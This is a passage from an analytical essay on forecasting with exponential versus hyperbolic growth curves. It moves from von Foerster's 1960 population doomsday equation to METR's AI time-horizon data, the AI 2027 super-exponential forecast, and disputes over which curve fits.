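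The failure also helps locate the mistake in the growth law. Von Foerster's group assumed that a larger population would cooperate better and so grow faster. As DeGeurin points out, they were right that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. But the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The population data ended in 1958, too early to show how common that choice would become.

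A formula's failure doesn't show that a rival formula was right. Population was about 3 billion in 1960, when the hyperbola's growth rate was 1.5% a year. An exponential with that population and rate gives 8.0 billion for 2026, within 4% of the actual figure. But actual growth rose to 2.1% and then fell to 0.8%, so the exponential came close only because its errors happened to cancel.

These misses also can't show whether a curve with a singularity is better or worse than one that stays finite. The population hyperbola becomes infinite at a specific date, while Kurzweil's double exponential never does, yet both failed because growth rates stopped rising. The later data are therefore evidence against continued acceleration in general, but they don't show which accelerating curve best described the earlier period.

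The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, calls the doomsday equation a warning against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha goes further and takes von Foerster's point to be that past data can't predict systems that adapt and regulate themselves. For technology, this seems too strong, since Farmer and Lafond could predict how large the errors of exponential forecasts would be across dozens of industries. But their method depends on a roughly steady trend, while a hyperbolic forecast needs the growth rate to keep rising in a particular way. A forecaster can publish the growth rate expected for each coming year along with the singular date. Comparing those rates with later data would have exposed the 1960 curve's break in the mid-1970s.

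## The same choice in forecasts of AI capability

AI forecasters choose among the same curves, but with a much shorter record. Their best-known series is METR's time horizon, which has lately doubled every few months, so a bad forecast can be proved wrong within a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, as calling METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

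### What the time horizon measures

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits the curve

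log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β·log₂(t),

where P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α sets how well the agent does on one-minute tasks, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which P is one half, which works out as 2^(α/β) minutes. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

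The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the last, for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
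| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The intervals widen because the test had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. METR estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

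METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

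The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The shape of the curve would change if the error grew with task length instead of multiplying every horizon by the same factor. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

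### A hyperbola and an exponential fitted on different scales

In August 2025, after METR measured GPT-5, the LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted the hyperbolic curve C/(T − t)^p to METR's time horizons. It reported that even the simplest version, with p = 1, had a third of the exponential's mean squared error.

The writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in hours and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both by their errors in hours. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because errors in hours come almost entirely from the longest horizons, where a fit to logarithms gives up some accuracy to fit the short ones better.

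Another user, gjm, found the mistake and refitted the exponential in hours, which reduced its total squared error from 1.29 to 0.107. The hyperbola with p = 2 had an error of 0.141 in gjm's first comparison and 0.209 in a later one, so the exponential fit better in both. It also fit better when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms.

Fitting both curves in hours makes the comparison fair, but it is a poor way to judge a long record. On gjm's exponential, GPT-4's horizon is 1.6 minutes, while METR's estimate at the time was 5.4 minutes. That miss by a factor of more than three adds only 0.004 to the total squared error. A 10% miss on GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then 2.3 hours, would add 13 times as much. The curve therefore follows the latest models, and its doubling time is 4.5 months, whereas METR's fit to the logarithms for 2019–2025 gave about seven months. METR compared the two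 curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit much better than the hyperbola.

The post's singularity dates show the same trade-off between T and p that Johansen and Sornette found in stock prices. The last column gives the growth rate p/(T − t) on 1 April 2025, calculated from the post's dates.

| Exponent p | Singular date T | Growth rate per year in April 2025 |
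|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 1.86 |

The growth rate of gjm's exponential is 1.84. The data determined little beyond the recent growth rate, so each extra unit of p postponed the predicted singularity by about six months. Higher exponents fitted better, but the writer preferred to stop at 3, partly because an AI that could do month-long tasks should be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. All three preferred dates have now passed. The last was two days after the singular date of the 1960 population curve.

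### Doublings that each take 10% less time

The timelines forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 has a super-exponential version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, so a first doubling of 3.6 months puts the singular date 36 months away. This is another way to get a hyperbolic curve, here with p = 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6.

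The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. The other curves start with the same growth rate, and the two other accelerating curves also start with the same acceleration.

| Curve | Months to a 167-hour horizon (a month of work) | Months to a 200,000-hour horizon (a century of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.8 | 47 |
| Log-quadratic | 7.1 | 32 |
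| Double exponential | 7.1 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic | 7.0 | 26 |

So most of the difference from an exponential forecast comes from the assumed acceleration, and much less from the singularity.

The blogger titotal published the best-known criticism in June 2025, arguing that the forecasters had assumed this curve without showing that it matched METR's earlier data, and that it gave nearly the same answer whatever horizon they started from. The arithmetic supports the second complaint. Starting from one hour instead of 40 hours delays the century-long horizon by only about four months on the hyperbolic curve, compared with 20 months on the exponential, and doesn't change the singular date. A forecast that uses this curve therefore depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the figure of 10%.

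The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model, but they still defended super-exponential growth. They argued that people can carry on with a project almost indefinitely, so an AI that matches them on projects of every length must have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also expected the step from one-year to two-year tasks to require fewer new skills than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasonable arguments for expecting this particular measure to become infinite at a finite date, but they don't support shortening each successive doubling time by 10% rather than 3% or 20%. At 10%, the date is ten times the length of the first doubling away. With the same first doubling, it would be 33 times that length away at 3% and five times at 20%.

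Their newer AI Futures Model relates the horizon to effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, rather than directly to time. It can let each doubling of the horizon take less effective compute than the last, and it accounts separately for AI speeding up AI research. Readers can therefore debate each source of acceleration on its own evidence.

Early results fell below the original curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that AI 2027's super-exponential curve predicted four hours by the end of 2025. METR later reported 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The forecast was about six times the measured value, although a first doubling that was too short could have caused this as easily as too much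 acceleration.

AI 2027's forecast looks further off for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work, and finds it more than 100 times too high for both. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and company work often isn't, so Naam's comparison mixes two kinds of task. That difference alone could have lowered the horizons without changing their growth rate, so the slower growth matters more than the lower level.

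### How a horizon can become infinite

An infinite time horizon may be possible, although an infinite computing speed is not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops failing. Ord writes that the METR horizon could similarly grow without limit as accuracy on a fairly narrow range of tasks approaches 100%.

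Little has to change in METR's own formula. For example, α could be 5, which means an agent completes 99.3% of one-minute tasks, while β, the penalty for task length, shrinks.

| β | 50% horizon, 2^(α/β) minutes | Success on a ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 hours | 60% |
| 0.25 | 17,500 hours | 94% |
| 0.1 | About 2 billion years | 98% |
| 0 | Infinite | 99.3% |

If β falls along a straight line to zero at date T, the horizon follows a curve of the form e^(1/(T − t)), which eventually outgrows every hyperbola. Meanwhile, success on the ten-hour task rises from 60% to 99.3% and stops there, so the singularity appears in the horizon but not in the success rate. The 50% horizon can become infinite without near-perfect reliability. An agent that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon.

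An infinite horizon on METR's tasks also wouldn't mean unlimited ability elsewhere. Ord points out that the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the tasks don't test. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

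### Exponential, break or smooth acceleration

A single exponential no longer seems to fit the whole record. METR's doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports a similar decline, from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its test in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had the opposite effect, because it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed early ones less.

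The shape of the trend also depends on the scale used to measure progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each task is for AI and finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the easy range. Measured by difficulty, early progress was probably slower than the horizons suggest, which would make the later speed-up larger.

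METR's estimates for four leading models give a rough idea of when growth sped up.

| Period | Growth in the horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 17-fold | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 5.3-fold | 113 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra (November 2025 to autumn 2026) | About 7.5-fold | Roughly 95–125 days |

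This looks like a break around the start of 2025 followed by steady exponential growth, but a hyperbola in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last also fits. If the hyperbola passes through the first two models' horizons, it reaches 5.3 hours in mid-December 2025, about three weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and 40 hours in mid-September 2026. With a break in February 2025 and a doubling every 113 days after that, the horizon reaches 40 hours in mid-October 2026. If it had kept doubling every 174 days, it would have reached 40 hours in September 2027.

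A one-month difference is far too small to distinguish the break from the hyperbola. Given GPT-4's confidence interval alone, the average doubling time in the first period could be between 136 and 229 days, and the last period compares results from different sets of tasks. These results therefore don't rule out the 10% rule. AI 2027's own curve was too high, but this version starts with a slower doubling.

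A more formal analysis also left the choice of curve open. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth patterns, including an exponential, a log-quadratic curve and one that levels off, to the individual task results in METR's newer data. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but the exponential reached a 125-year horizon in mid-2032 on average and the log-quadratic curve in late 2029. The writer also tried a curve with a singular date. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the writer's prior, as happens in a Bayesian analysis when the likelihood profile is flat. The writer did not fit a break, but thought that one around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 would fit the longer record better than a single straight line on the log scale.

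The proposed causes of the faster growth imply different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts growth at tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, attributes the change to rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. Developers can expand it quickly only until it takes up a large share of their computing budgets, so the post forecast that the faster pace would be temporary and growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

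The case for continued acceleration is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

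This is better evidence of a feedback loop than any curve fitted to horizons, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. It still doesn't identify the curve, because a single doubling of the rate between two periods fits a sudden change and a smooth acceleration equally well. The estimate also uses Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index, and METR's horizons for public models show no comparable doubling of the rate over the same year.

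The two curves that fit the horizons so far will soon be easy to tell apart. The hyperbola, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, reaches its singularity in October 2028. By September 2027, it implies a horizon of about a year and a half of full-time work, while steady doubling every 113 days implies just under eight weeks. That tenfold gap is large enough to detect despite METR's usual error of about a factor of two, provided that METR's tasks are long enough to measure either horizon.
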